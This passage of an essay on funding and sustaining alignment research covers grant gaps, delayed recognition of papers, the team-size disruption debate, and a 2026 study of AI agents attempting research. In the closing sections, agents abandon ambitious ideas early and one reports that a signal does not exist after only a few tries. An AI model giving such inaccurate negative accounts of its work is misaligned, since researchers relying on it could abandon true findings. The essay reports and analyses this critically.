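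In the study, a second source of money protected people almost completely. The study also suggests that a fast decision may matter as much as a large bridge grant. To help, the grant has to cover salaries, but a university administrator said that bridge money was more likely to go on one-time purchases such as equipment.

Longer grants would make gaps less frequent, but researchers may not value them much. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked academics how they would use hypothetical grants of randomly varied size and length. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks, and most effects were small. The academics were also very unwilling to give up money for more time. Answers about hypothetical grants are weaker evidence than a comparison of real ones, but these suggest that stretching one year's money over two years would do little for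 somebody without a secure job.

### Findings that wait years for attention

An orphaned finding isn't necessarily lost, because somebody may take it up decades later. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, measured how often this happens using the citations of 22 million papers. They draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to those in its best year, and add up how far the paper fell below the line in between:

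B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ),

where cₜ is the number of citations in year t, ℓₜ is the height of the line in that year, and the sum runs from publication to the best year. Suppose a paper gets no citations for four years and then 12 in the next. The line passes through 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12, so B is 3 + 6 + 9 = 18. A paper whose citations rise steadily along the line scores 0. One physics paper from 1951, which attracted little interest until 1994, scores 1,722.

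Ke and colleagues found no clear boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, because delays of every length occurred. Many of the most extreme papers waited more than 50 years for attention, often from researchers in another discipline. But the great majority of papers scored low for delayed recognition and got most of their attention early. A finding that nobody has used after several years is therefore much more likely to be forgotten than rediscovered. The sample leaves out papers with no citations.

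Researchers can take up a finding after a long wait only if it is still usable. The obfuscated arguments problem remained usable, but the strangest " petertodd" outputs did not.

Small teams may have to wait longer than large ones for their work to get attention. In *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2017) used a similar measure of delay and found that it was four times as high on average for papers by one or two people as for papers by ten-person teams. If this holds in alignment, a funder who judges a small team by the attention it gets in its first year will tend to underrate it. But the study covered only journal papers, while alignment researchers mostly publish at conferences and online.

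The better-known claim in the study, that small teams are more likely to disrupt a field, is now in dispute. It relies on an index that asks whether later papers cite a work alone or together with the sources it built on:

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R),

where F is the number of later papers that cite only the work, B here is the number that cite both the work and at least one of its sources, and R is the number that cite only the sources. With F = 6, B = 2 and R = 12, D is 4/20, or 0.2. Now suppose the same work had listed more sources, and two of the six papers also happened to cite one of the additions. F and B would both be 4, and D would fall to 0 although the work itself was no less original.

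Huang and Xie (2026) argue in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* that small teams score as more disruptive mostly because larger teams cite more sources. When they randomly deleted references until teams of every size had similar numbers of them, larger teams scored as more disruptive. Larger teams also scored higher on a new index that compares a paper with one source at a time.

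Lin, Yang and Wu replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (2026), showing that the new index classes almost all important work as disruptive. Of 107 Nobel Prize-winning papers that the original index classed as building on earlier work, the new one classed 106 as disruptive. They also found that, among papers with equally long reference lists, teams were still more likely than single authors to produce work that builds strongly on earlier work.

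That is a good objection to the new index, but it doesn't restore the original claim, because showing that large teams do more of one kind of work is different from showing that small teams do more of the other. Funders shouldn't rely on either side's result when deciding how large alignment teams should be. The finding about delay doesn't use the disputed index, so this argument doesn't affect it.

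### Whether AI agents could take over

If AI agents could continue abandoned research, losing a researcher would matter much less. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when a model's data has changed. They gave each question to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model use and access to graphics processors. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

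The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing machines, and people had to fix only one fault, in the software that ran the agents. Nearly all of the project's collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' main problem was judgement. They began with reasonable ideas, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and gave up on the most ambitious ones within ten hours. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of changing direction. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. After a few signals didn't work, one agent concluded that no such signal existed, which the original author called "a huge leap".

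Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew an AI had written the work, and they had their own preferred answers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to test newer models, which may well do better.

Continuing an orphaned project is in some ways easier than starting with only a question, because the earlier team has already chosen a method and often left code and a result to reproduce. An agent that can debug an experiment for six days could probably get many old repositories running again for much less than a typical small grant. The agents in the study also wrote a script that reproduced all their results, which many human teams never do.

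Agents' tendency to give up early would be a serious problem here. If an agent ran a weak test of an old finding and reported that the finding did not replicate, people could abandon a result that is true. Someone who knows the subject should therefore check negative results especially carefully.

Maintenance also suits agents better than open-ended research, because tests can show whether a repair worked. TransformerLens is already trying this with adapters that Claude drafts. But the study by Kirgis and colleagues is weak evidence about how well agents would maintain shared software for years, because its agents wrote new code for their own use and left it in a sprawling set of folders. Even if agents do much of the repair work, a shared library will probably still need a human maintainer.
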